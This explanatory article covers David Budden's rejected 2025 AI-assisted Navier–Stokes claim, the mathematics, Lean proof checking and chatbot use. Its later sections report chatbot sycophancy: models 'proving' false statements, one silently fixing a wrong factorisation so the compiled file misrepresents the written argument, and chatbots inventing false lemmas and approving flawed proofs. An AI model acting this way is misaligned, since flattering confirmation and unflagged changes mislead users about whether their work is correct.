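# David Budden's AI-assisted Navier–Stokes claim and its rejection

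## The Navier–Stokes prize problem and how a computer checks a proof

In December 2025 David Budden, a former engineering director at Google DeepMind, announced that he had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem with the help of ChatGPT and other chatbots. The problem concerns the equations that describe how a viscous fluid such as water moves. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Budden publicly bet money on the claim and posted files written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a mathematical proof step by step. Mathematicians who read the files found no solution to the problem in them.

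### The equations

Imagine a fluid that fills all of three-dimensional space. At each point $x$ and each time $t \ge 0$ it has a velocity $u(x,t)$, which is a vector with three components, and a pressure $p(x,t)$, which is a single number. If the fluid has constant density (taken as 1 here), the incompressible Navier–Stokes equations are

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = \nu\Delta u - \nabla p + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0,$$

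together with a given starting velocity $u(x,0) = u_0(x)$.

The first equation is Newton's second law for a small parcel of fluid, with acceleration on the left and forces on the right. The term $\partial u/\partial t$ is the change in velocity at a fixed point. The term $(u\cdot\nabla)u$ is the change a parcel undergoes because it moves to a place where the fluid flows differently. For example, water speeds up when it enters a narrow stretch of pipe, even if the flow at every fixed point is steady. On the right, $-\nabla p$ pushes fluid from high pressure towards low. The term $\nu\Delta u$ is friction between neighbouring bits of fluid. The viscosity $\nu > 0$ sets how strongly this friction evens out differences in velocity. The last term, $f$, is called the forcing and represents any outside force, such as gravity. The second equation makes the fluid incompressible, so as much fluid flows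 into any small region as flows out.

Most of the difficulty comes from the term $(u\cdot\nabla)u$, which multiplies the velocity by its own derivatives. Doubling the velocity everywhere quadruples this term but only doubles the friction term. In a fast enough flow, $(u\cdot\nabla)u$, which can sharpen differences in velocity, might therefore overpower the friction that smooths them.

### What the prize problem asks

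The Navier–Stokes problem is to prove whether a fluid that starts with a smooth velocity always has a smooth solution for all time, or whether the solution can fail at some finite moment because some quantity grows without bound. A smooth velocity can be differentiated any number of times and has no jumps or infinities. Such a failure is called a blow-up, singularity or breakdown. Press reports often describe the task as "solving the Navier–Stokes equations", a phrase Cook objects to in *Navier-Stokes in the news*. The problem does not require a formula for the flow, and engineers have solved the equations numerically for decades.

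*Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation* (Fefferman, 2022), the official description of the problem, lists the main partial results. Every smooth start gives a smooth solution for at least a short time, and if the starting velocity is small enough, the solution stays smooth forever. If a solution does break down at a time $T$, its velocity becomes unbounded as $T$ approaches. In 1934 Jean Leray showed that solutions always exist in a weaker sense, in which the equations need only hold after averaging against smooth test functions, but nobody could show that these solutions were smooth. Later work proved that any singular points must be too sparse to fill even a curve in space and time. This did not rule out singular points, so the main question stayed open.

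To give solvers some leeway, Fefferman asked for a proof of any one of four statements:

- **A.** In the whole of space, with no forcing ($f = 0$), every smooth, incompressible starting velocity that dies away fast at infinity has a smooth solution for all time, with bounded energy.
- **B.** The same holds for flows that repeat periodically in space, again with no forcing.
- **C.** In the whole of space, there are a smooth starting velocity and a smooth force $f$, both dying away fast, for which no smooth solution with bounded energy exists for all time.
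- **D.** The same breakdown happens for some periodic flow, again with a smooth force allowed.

A and C could both be true, because C allows a force and A does not. Refuting A means showing that some starting velocity leads to breakdown with no force acting. That would also prove C, since zero counts as a smooth force. But proving C would not necessarily refute A, because a fluid might always stay smooth when left alone and still break down under a particular force.

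This confuses people who know the subject. In January 2026, Tomas Skrivan wrote the statements out in Lean in a discussion on the Lean community's forum (Freeman, 2026, *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes*). Another member asked whether it was at least easy to see that they could not both be true. Skrivan answered, "Surprisingly, I'm not sure", and then pointed to the force.

A and C cannot both be false, because if A fails then C holds. The combined statement "A or C" is therefore true by logic alone, and proving it does not solve the problem. The solver has to prove a particular one. The same is true of B and D.

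When Budden made his announcement, nobody had proved any of the four. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* proved C and D in September 2026, using a nonzero force. For the reason just given, that left A and B open, and they stayed open for about ten weeks. Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) then reported a proof by Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster that blow-up can happen with no force, which makes the hoped-for smoothness false.

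### Why bounded energy does not prevent blow-up

There is a tempting short argument for smoothness. Multiply the first equation by $u$ and integrate over all of space. With no forcing, the pressure term and the awkward term $(u\cdot\nabla)u$ both drop out, because the fluid is incompressible, and what remains is

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\frac12\int |u|^2\,dx = -\nu\int |\nabla u|^2\,dx.$$

The left side is the rate of change of the kinetic energy, and the right side is never positive, so the energy never increases. How could a fluid with a limited amount of energy reach infinite speed?

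It could do so by concentrating. Energy is the square of the speed added up over a volume, and a very small volume can hold a very high speed at little cost. The equations themselves permit this. If $u(x,t)$ is a solution without forcing, then so is

$$u_\lambda(x,t) = \lambda\,u(\lambda x, \lambda^2 t)$$

for any $\lambda > 0$. Take $\lambda = 10$. The new flow is ten times smaller in every direction and ten times faster. The square of the speed has gone up by a factor of 100 and the volume has gone down by a factor of 1,000, so the energy is a tenth of what it was. The smaller and more violent the flow, the less energy it needs, which means that a bound on energy is weakest exactly where trouble would start. The technical word for this is *supercritical*.

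In two dimensions, the same calculation shows the area falling by a factor of only 100, which exactly offsets the rise in the square of the speed. The energy bound therefore still constrains the flow at every scale, and Olga Ladyzhenskaya proved decades ago that two-dimensional flows stay smooth. *Navier–Stokes Existence or Breakdown*, a set of notes from a lecture by the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano, gives a second difference between the two cases. In three dimensions, the equation for the fluid's local spin, or vorticity $\omega = \nabla\times u$, contains the term $(\omega\cdot\nabla)u$, which vanishes in two dimensions. This term describes vortex stretching, in which a spinning tube of fluid spins faster as it is pulled longer and thinner, much as a skater does with arms drawn in.

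This shows that one line of argument against blow-up fails, not that blow-up happens. Tao (2014) made the failure precise in *Finite time blowup for an averaged three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equation*. He replaced the term $(u\cdot\nabla)u$ with an averaged version that obeys the same energy identity and essentially all the same standard upper bounds, then constructed solutions of the altered equation that blow up in finite time. Any proof of smoothness that uses only the energy identity and those bounds must contain a mistake, because it would work just as well for Tao's altered equation, where the conclusion is false. Before reading the details of a claimed proof of A or B, specialists can therefore ask where it uses something about the true equations that the averaged ones lack.

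The blow-up of September 2026 follows the pattern expected from the scaling. In OpenAI's flow, whenever the time left before the blow-up shrinks by a factor of 100, the speed in the vortex core rises about tenfold and the core's energy falls by nearly the same factor.

### Clay's conditions for the prize

Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), which date from September 2018, a solution can win the prize money only after it appears in a "Qualifying Outlet", normally a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute with named editors and a published refereeing process. At least two years must then pass, and by then the solution must have won general acceptance among mathematicians around the world. The institute alone judges whether it has.

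Even then, a solution is only eligible for a closer look. If the institute decides to consider it, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including at least two experts in the field, and makes its decision after they report. For Navier–Stokes, an answer in either direction can win, but it must address the problem as the official description defines it, not a closely related question. The institute accepts no direct submissions and doesn't have to explain its decisions. It doesn't expect to overlook a plausible solution, which its rules describe as "effectively unmissable".

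The rules do not mention computer-checked proofs. Even a flawless Lean file posted online would not by itself start the two-year waiting period, although the Clay Mathematics Institute may relax its conditions on where a solution is published if experts advise that the published solution is probably correct. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, the institute welcomed the news that the problem had "apparently been settled" and described the prize process as "deliberately unhurried" in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026).

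### How Lean checks a proof

Leonardo de Moura developed the first version of Lean at Microsoft in 2013 as a tool for proving that computer code is correct. By 2026, when the computer scientist Lance Fortnow published the post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* on the blog Computational Complexity, mathematicians had used Lean to check research-level proofs, and AI systems were writing most of the code for them. Users usually build on Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics that volunteers have formalised, and cite its theorems as an author would cite a textbook.

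Three lines are enough to show the idea:

```lean
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a :=
  Nat.add_comm a b
theorem swap' (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := sorry
```

The first line states a claim, named `swap`, that $a + b = b + a$ for any two natural numbers $a$ and $b$. The second line proves it by citing the known theorem that addition can be done in either order. The kernel, a small program at Lean's core, checks that the text after `:=` proves the statement before it. If the author had cited the corresponding theorem about multiplication, the check would have failed with an error. A file that passes without errors *compiles*.

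The third line repeats the statement under a new name, with the word `sorry` in place of a proof. This also compiles. Lean prints a warning but treats the theorem as proved. People writing long proofs use `sorry` to mark gaps they will fill in later, and Skrivan ended the Lean versions of the Navier–Stokes statements with it because they were open problems. But Lean accepts `sorry` for any statement, even a false one, so the line would still compile if the statement were $2 + 2 = 5$.

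An axiom can also stand in for a missing proof. Lean has a few standard axioms, on which almost all of Mathlib rests, and users may add their own. Somebody could declare statement A as an axiom on one line and "prove" it on the next by citing that axiom, and the file would compile without a warning. This is easy to spot in two lines but much harder in two thousand, where the axiom may be a technical-looking estimate that contains the whole difficulty of the problem. The command `#print axioms`, followed by the name of a theorem, lists every unproved assumption the theorem depends on, including any `sorry` in an earlier step.

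The command does not list conditions inside the theorem itself. A theorem of the form "if this estimate holds, then solutions stay smooth" may have a complete and correct proof, with no `sorry` and no added axioms, even if the estimate is unproved. Such conditions are not always a sign of trouble. Faisal (2026), in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, reported that Alpöge and Buckmaster's formal proof, about 600,000 lines of Lean, assumes that a certain numerical profile exists, and that the pair had not yet released the data for it. The computer has checked that the blow-up follows from the profile, but the profile must be checked separately.

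### What to ask of a Lean proof

Evaluating a claimed theorem based on a Lean file means asking whether the file compiles, whether the result rests on `sorry` or on added axioms, and whether the formal statement matches the problem it is supposed to express. A computer can check the first two, but the third needs a human reader who understands both Lean and the mathematics.

Compiling is the minimum requirement. Lean and Mathlib keep changing, and code written for one version may not compile in the next, so a fair test uses the author's versions. An author who wants others to check the work will say which versions to use.

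A bug in the kernel might let a false proof through. People have found small ones, and members of the Lean forum list several extra programs that guard against them. An anonymous commenter on the Computational Complexity post had gathered from better-informed people that such bugs seem to matter only when somebody goes looking for them, and that a Lean proof is more likely to fail because its statement was coded wrongly. The experience of people who write formal statements for a living suggests the same.

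A wrongly coded statement is called a *misformalisation*. It differs in meaning from the mathematical problem, so a proof of it proves something else. Leaving out a single word can cause this. If somebody types statement C into Lean but forgets to require that the force $f$ be smooth, the statement has a trivial proof, even though it still has the equations and name of a Millennium Prize Problem. The proof uses any force with a sudden jump. If $u$ and $p$ are smooth, then every other term in the equation is smooth, and smooth terms cannot add up to something with a jump, so no smooth solution exists. Lean would correctly accept this argument, because it is a valid proof of the statement as typed. Lean would also accept a trivial proof of the statement "A or C".

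Even careful people commonly make mistakes of this kind. Yaël Dillies, who reviews contributions to Formal Conjectures, a public collection of open problems in Lean that Google DeepMind maintains, admitted in Freeman's thread to approving wrong statements the week before. Skrivan had doubts about fine points of the new Navier–Stokes version, such as whether the equation should hold for $t > 0$ or $t \ge 0$.

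If a program proves a supposed Millennium problem in five lines, the statement is almost certainly wrong. Eric Wieser suggested in the same thread that AI systems would find errors this way as they worked through easier known results written in the same terms. But failure to find a short proof does not show that the statement is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that resolving the ambiguities of ordinary mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve.

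Their paper also warns that a Lean file can compile even when the written proof that often comes with it is wrong. They gave a chatbot a true claim, that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \ge 0$ whenever $x \ge -1$, with a wrong proof that factorised the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ instead of $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. When they asked it to put this argument into Lean, the chatbot corrected the error without saying so and returned a proof that compiled. Anyone who took the compiled file as a check on the written argument would have wrongly concluded that the argument was sound.

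For Navier–Stokes, the reader's job is at least manageable. The general result of Bastounis and colleagues covers every possible mathematical text, whereas Fefferman's four statements and their conditions fill little more than a page. Skrivan's first Lean version of A and C, including every definition it needed beyond Mathlib, ran to fewer than fifty lines. A specialist can compare the Lean version with Fefferman's text condition by condition, without reading the proof.

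## The announcement of December 2025 and why it was noticed

Budden appears to have come to the Navier–Stokes problem from computing. Business News' *David Budden*, a short profile on an Australian business site, describes a man of that name with a PhD in computer vision and artificial intelligence, postdoctoral work at MIT and a 2014 world title in robot soccer. *David M. Budden*, an entry in a database of computer science authors, lists at least 25 papers between 2012 and 2018 and posts at the University of Newcastle in Australia, a systems biology laboratory in Melbourne and MIT's computer science laboratory. These fields are all outside the analysis of partial differential equations, the branch of mathematics to which the prize problem belongs. Neither entry mentions the Navier–Stokes claim, so linking them to the man who made it is an inference, though the name and the background in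 AI fit.

The main account of Budden's later career is Jones (2026), *If This Can Happen to an Ex-DeepMind Leader*, an episode of a daily programme on AI. Jones calls Budden a former director of engineering at Google DeepMind and the founder and chief executive of a company. A machine-made transcript of the episode, Learning Library's *Preventing LLM-Induced Psychosis at Work*, gives the company's name as "Pingu", but this may well be wrong, since the transcript also misspells Budden's surname as "Buden" and "Button". Jones and the members of the Lean forum who discussed the claim say that Budden had left DeepMind, but not when he worked there.

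### From the first posts to the missed date

Budden made the claim on X, where most of the argument about it took place. According to Jones, he published a set of equations produced with ChatGPT 5.2, and what he called a Lean proof, over the weekend of 20 December 2025. He then promised the full proof by a date the transcript gives as "December first". That cannot be right for a promise made after the 20th, and the date was probably the 31st. A $10,000 bet he had made required him to upload a paper to the preprint server arXiv during 2025, which would have given him the same deadline.

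By Sunday 21 December, the play-money site Manifold had a prediction market on the claim, *Outcome of David Budden's Navier-Stokes Lean proof claim* (2025). Most of the options described ways the proof could fail. That day, the market's creator ruled that if Budden released several versions, the most complete would count. Around 23 December, the mathematician Elliot Glazer, who had been coaching Budden in Lean, commented on the market that everyone agreed one of Budden's files, `ns-lite.lean`, was invalid.

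Budden had not released the full proof by the end of the year. When Freeman asked on the Lean forum on 2 January 2026 where people were discussing the claim, Eric Wieser answered that there was little to discuss "in the absence of the promised Lean file". The next day Jason Rute, who works on automated theorem proving, listed what Budden had shared up to then: two files posted on separate occasions, a third sent privately to Glazer, and at least one screenshot. The screenshot showed errors Budden was still trying to fix, and Rute had heard nothing of him since.

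On 5 January Wieser quoted a new post in which Budden swore at Lean, said that he still meant to finish, and described himself as "fighting an uphill battle with mathlib, not with LLMs". He blamed Mathlib rather than his argument. One of his complaints was that code that worked in his own copy of Lean failed in the web version.

It is unclear whether Budden had announced a finished proof or one he expected to finish. Jones understood him to have already published a Lean proof, with a fuller one to follow. Rute came to think Budden had only expected to finish one. Budden had talked about writing all the code at the last minute, and Rute took this to mean that no complete Lean proof had ever existed and that the public claims were "ambitious promises to deliver". Budden himself seems to have made a similar distinction. Mirek Olšák, another member of the forum, noted that when one of Budden's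 files finally compiled, Budden presented its contents as basic results only. That description is more modest than many of his critics gave him credit for, but it is hard to reconcile with betting thousands of dollars on a proof due within days.

### Which of the four statements he claimed

It is not clear which of Fefferman's four statements Budden meant. The best clue is a secondhand description from Freeman, a newcomer to the forum who was looking for the discussion. Freeman described the claim as a Lean proof that the equations are "well behaved". This suggests smoothness, and so statement A or B, but the wording may not be Budden's.

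Other descriptions do not specify whether Budden was claiming that smooth solutions exist or that they break down. The bet was on "a solution to the Navier-Stokes Smoothness and Existence problem", which a proof of any of the four would have satisfied. According to Tomas Skrivan, Budden also said he was working from a formal statement published by LeanDojo, a project that builds AI tools for Lean, but that statement joins the two outcomes with an "or".

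Budden therefore most likely meant A or B, and the two are about equally likely. If so, he was claiming to have proved something false. Nobody could have known that in December 2025, because Alpöge and Buckmaster's proof came almost a year later.

People listened to Budden partly because of his link to DeepMind, but the DeepMind team working on fluids was trying to prove the opposite of what he claimed.

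### What DeepMind was doing

In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, gave the German newspaper Die Zeit a forecast about the company's work on a Millennium problem. The creator of another Manifold market, *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?*, paraphrased him as saying that DeepMind would have a solution in the next year to year and a half, which meant between January and July 2026. In June 2025 the Spanish newspaper El País reported that the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano and a DeepMind team were working together on Navier–Stokes, and the same market creator concluded from the article that a solution was "imminent".

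Readers on the Lean forum received this news coolly. In *DeepMind and Navier Stokes*, the thread opened by Nguyễn (2025), Leni Aniva replied within minutes, "I'll believe it when I see it", and asked why the team had not started with a less heavily studied problem. Rute guessed that the team would use AI to find starting conditions that seemed to lead to blowup in simulations, study them, and then look for a rigorous proof. He added that Gómez-Serrano had already done something like this for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction ($\nu = 0$), but only after someone else had shown that they blow up.

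The group's September 2025 paper was about unstable singularities. A stable singularity still forms if the starting flow is disturbed slightly, while even the slightest disturbance prevents an unstable one from forming. Earlier computer searches had mostly found stable singularities. According to the abstract, which Nguyễn's thread reproduces, researchers do not expect stable singularities in the Euler or Navier–Stokes equations when the fluid has no walls, so anyone searching for a singularity there needs a way to find unstable ones.

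The difficulty is that an ordinary simulation moves forward in small steps of time, and each step adds a rounding error. However small the errors are, they are enough to topple the pencil. The way round this is to look for a *self-similar* blow-up, which keeps a single shape while it shrinks and intensifies. In its simplest form, for the Euler equations, the vorticity (the local spin of the fluid) is

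$$\omega(x,t) = \frac{1}{T-t}\;\Omega\!\left(\frac{x}{(T-t)^{1+\lambda}}\right),$$

where $T$ is the moment of blow-up. As $t$ approaches $T$, the factor in front grows without bound and the region containing the shape $\Omega$ shrinks to nothing, at a rate that depends on the number $\lambda$. Substituting this formula into the equations makes time drop out. What remains is an equation for one fixed shape and one number, and solving it requires no steps through time, so there is nothing to topple.

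The team represented the unknown shape with small neural networks that had thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, compared with many billions in a large chatbot. Training adjusts the network to reduce the *residual*, the amount by which the candidate shape fails to satisfy the equation. In one of the paper's demonstrations, the largest residual fell to about $10^{-8}$ after 50,000 rounds of adjustment, which took around three hours on a single A100 graphics chip. For some solutions, the team's accuracy came close to the limit of the hardware's double-precision arithmetic, about sixteen significant digits.

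In this way they found several new families of unstable singularities in the Euler equations for a fluid with a boundary and in a simpler model of fluid seeping through a porous material. They also noticed a simple formula relating the rate of each blow-up to its degree of instability. The formula fit the solutions they had computed, but they had not derived it.

The September paper was a serious advance in the search for a blow-up, but it did not contain a blow-up of the Navier–Stokes equations. A small residual shows that a candidate nearly solves the equation, but a proof must still show that an exact solution lies nearby. The abstract describes the team's precision as good enough for computer-assisted proofs of that kind. Scientific American, describing the same collaboration's work on a frictionless fluid swirling in a cylinder, warned that proving the apparent blow-up might take years.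 The Clay problem also requires friction and a fluid without boundaries, whereas that apparent blow-up was near the cylinder's edge.

### What the connection was worth

Budden was not an author of that paper, as Wieser pointed out on the forum in January. The correction was needed because Skrivan, who asked "Who is this guy?", had the impression that people were taking Budden more seriously than anyone else who had asked a chatbot to solve an open problem.

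Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and a prominent advocate of Lean, wrote in Freeman's thread that the claim had "some extra credence" at the very beginning because Budden had once had a connection with DeepMind, and people knew that DeepMind was thinking about Navier–Stokes. This credence lasted a few hours, and for Buzzard it ended on the first day, when Budden offered as evidence Lean code that did not compile.

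Budden's connection to DeepMind convincingly explains the attention his claim drew in the first few hours. An outsider in December 2025 could reasonably think that DeepMind was near a result, and might suppose that a former director knew something about it. But the connection was weak. Budden was not on the paper. The team was looking for singularities, so its progress was, if anything, a reason to expect news of a blow-up, and Budden had apparently claimed that there were no singularities. His method also had little in common with the team's, since he was working with general-purpose chatbots and they had built small networks to solve one equation at a time.

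But Buzzard's explanation does not cover the next two weeks, when the people best placed to judge the claim had already lost interest. On 2 January he complained that a journalist had contacted him about the affair that day. Alex Kontorovich, another mathematician on the forum, was ignoring such requests in the hope that the story would go away. By then Budden's DeepMind title no longer made the proof more believable, but it made the failure a better story, and Jones put "Ex-DeepMind Leader" in the name of the episode.

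The money at stake also drew attention. Wieser observed that engaging with Budden at the right moment could have earned somebody $10,000, even if it was a poor use of an academic's time. Olšák gave a harsher view, which he called the common belief, that Budden was nowhere near a solution and was making bold claims to attract attention to his new startup. Olšák gave no evidence about the motive, and Budden might have placed the same bets if he sincerely believed he had the proof. Olšák also thought people should appreciate Budden's interest in Lean.

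### Why many readers were already wary

Two months earlier, in October 2025, a similar announcement had gone wrong. Kevin Weil, a vice-president of OpenAI, wrote on social media that the company's model GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more, according to Telecomlive's *Google DeepMind CEO calls ‘Maths breakthrough’ claim of leading OpenAI researcher, ‘Embarrassing’*. Erdős problems are the many problems that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed during his career. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs the website that tracks them, which had listed the ten as open.

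Futurism's *Do the Math* reported that Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems. On Bloom's site, "open" meant only that he did not know of a published solution, but Weil had taken it to mean that none existed. Hassabis called the episode embarrassing. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused OpenAI of falling for its own hype.

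The two mistakes were different. The Erdős solutions were real mathematics that other people had already published, and finding them in scattered literature was useful work, wrongly described. Everyone agreed that Navier–Stokes was still open, so the same misunderstanding could not arise, and a claim to have solved it depended entirely on whether there was a proof. Still, anyone who had followed the October episode had just seen a senior executive at a leading AI company announce a mathematical breakthrough that a specialist quickly refuted, so a former director at another such company could expect more skepticism.

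Budden was not the only person with doubtful credentials to claim this prize. The blogger aphyr wrote in *trudging through nonsense* about the company Prothean Systems, which said in October that it had passed all 400 tests on a benchmark that had only 120, and later announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

At one reading, traders on Manifold put the chance that the mathematical community would accept Budden's proof at 2%, and the chance that Gómez-Serrano and DeepMind would publish a solution by 2027 at 22%. Both markets were small and used play money, and their deadlines differed, so the exact figures mean little. But traders evidently did not trust Budden's claim as much as they would have trusted one from DeepMind, even though he had been a director there.

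## How ChatGPT and other chatbots were used

People who read Budden's posts on X have described his method only in outline. They say a chatbot produced equations, the equations became Lean code, and Budden asked a chatbot to check the work. Nobody has established how much of the mathematics was his own.

### What Budden did with the chatbots

ChatGPT 5.2 is the only model that anyone confidently links to the claim. Jones described the equations as driven by it. Learning Library's automatic transcript of the remark reads "5.2 to prodriven", most likely a mishearing of "5.2 Pro-driven", which would mean GPT-5.2 Pro, OpenAI's more expensive version for hard problems. Budden may have used other chatbots too, since he wrote of "LLMs" in the plural (large language models, the technology behind chatbots). Mirek Olšák mentioned Google's Gemini in Freeman's thread, but only while guessing which chatbot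 might have written the first file.

OpenAI's *Advancing science and math with GPT‑5.2* (2025), which describes the model as the company's strongest yet for mathematics and science, came out on 11 December, nine days before the weekend of Budden's first posts. Unless he had early access, he cannot have worked with GPT-5.2 for long and must have used something else for any earlier work. Jones spoke of "3 or 4 days" but did not explain the figure.

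Trying the model on hard mathematics was reasonable. OpenAI had spent a year working with scientists to learn where its models helped and where they fell short. Those scientists could judge the answers in their own fields, but Budden's known training was in computer vision and computational biology.

The first Lean file puzzled Olšák. It had so many errors that he suspected nobody had tried to run Lean on it. He imagined that it came from asking ChatGPT or Gemini to "Translate this math document into Lean". He was guessing, since he had not seen a prompt, but the guess is reasonable because running Lean on a file shows the errors at once.

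A weaker clue to AI use is the Lean command `native_decide`, which critics said appeared in Budden's early code. The command settles a question by running compiled code and trusting the answer. In *Automated verification of native_decide*, GasStationManager (2025) named three AI systems known to write proofs with it and expected to see more of them, but considered most of its uses in AI proofs harmless. People use the command too, so it cannot show on its own who wrote the file.

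Budden's method changed over the following two weeks. Jason Rute thought that Elliot Glazer's coaching had taught Budden to use Lean correctly. By early January, Budden was working through Lean's error messages and no longer relied only on a chatbot's opinion. Rute complained that Budden had never been open about how he had installed Lean or which version he had. Budden also had not shared a complete project with the configuration file that lists the libraries Lean should load. Without these details, other people could not easily repeat his work.

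Neither Jones nor the forum members report what Budden regarded as his own contribution. His remark that he was fighting Mathlib and "not LLMs" suggests that he thought the chatbots' part was going well. It is unclear from the remark whether he gave them his own idea to work out or asked them for the idea too. Tomas Skrivan assumed that Budden had asked them for the idea, but Skrivan had only just heard of him.

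Using a chatbot to translate a proof into Lean is not suspicious in itself. Rute (2025) observed in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* in December 2025 that established mathematicians were finding that this often worked, even if they did not know Lean well. They started with a proof they understood, so they still had it if the chatbot failed to translate it.

Translating a proof into Lean with ChatGPT could still be slow. In October 2025 Tao (2025) shared a paper by Boris Alexeev and a co-author on an Erdős problem. They had used ChatGPT to write their proof in Lean. One step relied on a fact most people would quickly accept, that a finite group has an even number of members if each is paired with another member. Getting ChatGPT to prove this formally was "a multi-day struggle" and took 250 lines, many of them on trivialities.

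In December 2025, Budden's schedule would have been very hard to meet even with a correct proof on paper. He had about ten days between his first posts and the end of the year, and he was promising a proof about partial differential equations, where Mathlib had much less to build on. Chatbots improved quickly afterward, and a year later a Lean proof of several hundred thousand lines was possible.

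### Confirming and adversarial prompts

Budden shared some of his prompts, and Jones reported that readers noticed he had asked the AI to check his work "in a confirmatory way", as if he wanted to hear that the problem had been solved. Jones quoted none of the prompts and did not name the readers, so this account is thirdhand. Jones also disclaimed any mathematical expertise and described the prize problem loosely. But judging whether a prompt invites disagreement takes no mathematics, so on that point Jones's report deserves more weight than the verdict on the proof.

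An invented example shows the difference. Suppose that somebody trying to prove smoothness has written down this lemma: there is a single constant $C$ such that every smooth, incompressible velocity field $v$ that dies away at infinity satisfies

$$\max_x |v(x)| \le C\sqrt{E}, \qquad E = \frac12\int |v|^2\,dx.$$

Under the lemma, a flow with little energy could not be fast anywhere. The lemma is false because a smaller, proportionally faster copy of a flow has less energy. If any such flow is made 100 times smaller in every direction and 100 times faster, its energy drops to a hundredth. The left side of the inequality is then 100 times larger and the right side ten times smaller, so the inequality fails for any fixed $C$ once the flow is shrunk and sped up enough.

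A confirming prompt might read:

> Lemma 4 is the last step in my proof of the Navier–Stokes problem. It shows that the energy controls the maximum speed. Please check it, fill in any missing details and confirm that the argument is rigorous.

An adversarial prompt about the same lemma might read:

> Someone claims that the energy of a flow controls its maximum speed. Try to break this claim. Look for a flow with tiny energy and a very high speed, and work out both numbers. If you can't find one, identify the first step of the attached proof that doesn't follow.

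In both prompts, the user asks for a check. But in the confirming prompt, the user also tells the chatbot that the lemma is their own, that a great deal depends on it, and what the answer should be. The request to fill in missing details is even more harmful, because there is no correct way to fill them in, so a chatbot that complies has to make something up.

In the adversarial prompt, the user asks for a counterexample, given as a flow and two numbers, which the user can check with the arithmetic above without trusting the chatbot. This matters more than the prompt's hostile tone. A chatbot told to find a mistake may report one in a correct proof, so its rejection is no more reliable than its approval.

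### How often chatbots prove false statements

Chatbots tend to agree with users partly because of how companies train them. People rate sample answers, training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer, and people often prefer to hear that they are right. Researchers call this *sycophancy*. Kevin Buzzard complained in Rute's thread that cranks would not read any guidance about Lean and would believe a chatbot "taught to be sycophantic". He was writing about cranks in general and did not name Budden.

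In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) measured how often language models sycophantically "prove" false mathematical statements instead of pointing out that they are false. They had a language model alter advanced problems from 2025 competitions to make the statements false, and an expert reviewed the results. They then asked leading models to prove the altered statements and used another language model to grade the answers. GPT-5, the best model they tested, gave sycophantic answers 29% of the time. Changing how they queried the models, or training a model further on examples of this behavior, reduced the rate substantially but did not eliminate sycophancy.

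If Budden was claiming smoothness, he was in much the same position as a user in this experiment, asking for a proof of a false statement. The 29% figure does not apply directly to his case, because the benchmark tested models older than GPT-5.2. Its problems also came from competitions, where a capable model has a fair chance of finding the true answer, whereas an open problem has no known answer.

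A related fault is correcting a mistake but leaving the user believing the original argument. The chatbot that Bastounis and colleagues tested did this with the wrong factorisation, though a single demonstration doesn't show how often the fault occurs.

### How the loop produces a long false proof

The false lemma about energy and speed is enough to "solve" the prize problem in three steps:

1. With no forcing, the energy of the fluid never increases.
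2. By the lemma, the maximum speed therefore stays below a fixed limit.
3. A smooth solution can break down only if its speed becomes unbounded, so it never breaks down.

The first and last steps of the argument are true, but the lemma between them, which contains the whole difficulty of the problem, is false. This kind of error can arise unintentionally. A user who has the energy bound and wants smoothness can ask a chatbot to connect the two, and the chatbot will supply the kind of statement that usually appears at that point in a paper. The lemma looks plausible because it resembles real theorems. In three dimensions, the size of a velocity field and the size of its second derivatives together limit its maximum speed, but the false lemma leaves out the derivatives.

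When a user asks a chatbot to justify a lemma that was added to fill a gap in a proof, the chatbot may cite a "standard embedding theorem" and write half a page of correct calculation around the citation. If the user then asks for a clean draft, the lemma gets a number, and later sections refer to it by that number. If the user pastes this draft into a new conversation, the chatbot has a document that presents the lemma as established and no record of why it was added.

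The user then asks a second chatbot whether the proof is correct. Most of it is, since smoothness does follow from the lemma, and a reviewer that checks whether each step follows from the one before may approve the whole document. If it instead objects that the lemma needs more support, the user takes the objection back to the first chatbot, which supplies another lemma. The proof is now longer and has been through a review, but the difficulty has moved into the new lemma, where it is harder to see.

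Suppose the proof had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right before the second chatbot reviewed it, and that this chatbot approves every correct proof and half of the wrong ones. Its approval would raise the chance to about 1 in 500. If ten such chatbots approved the proof and their mistakes were independent, the chance would rise to about 1 in 2. But chatbots learn from much the same text, and here they all receive the same draft with the same request, so they may all miss the same errors, in which case ten approvals would be no stronger evidence than one.

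A chatbot's approval may provide no evidence that a proof is right. Someone who revises a proof until a chatbot approves it will eventually get approval whether the proof is right or wrong, so the approval leaves the odds that the proof is right at 1 in 1,000.

No published account shows that Budden's equations grew in this way. Rute described the early files as circular and full of axioms and assumptions. One would expect such files if the equations had grown this way, but also if a beginner had put in assumptions as placeholders, meaning to prove them later.

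### What Lean adds to the loop

Lean should break the loop, because it checks a lemma the same way regardless of who wrote it or how much the user wants it to be true. If the proof of the lemma is half a page of calculation around a false citation, the file will not compile. If the user then pastes the error message back into the chatbot and asks for a fix, one easy fix is to declare the lemma as an axiom, which removes the errors but leaves the gap in the proof. Rute accepted that an author might reasonably assume an important earlier result that is too hard to put into Lean, but he warned that each axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust".

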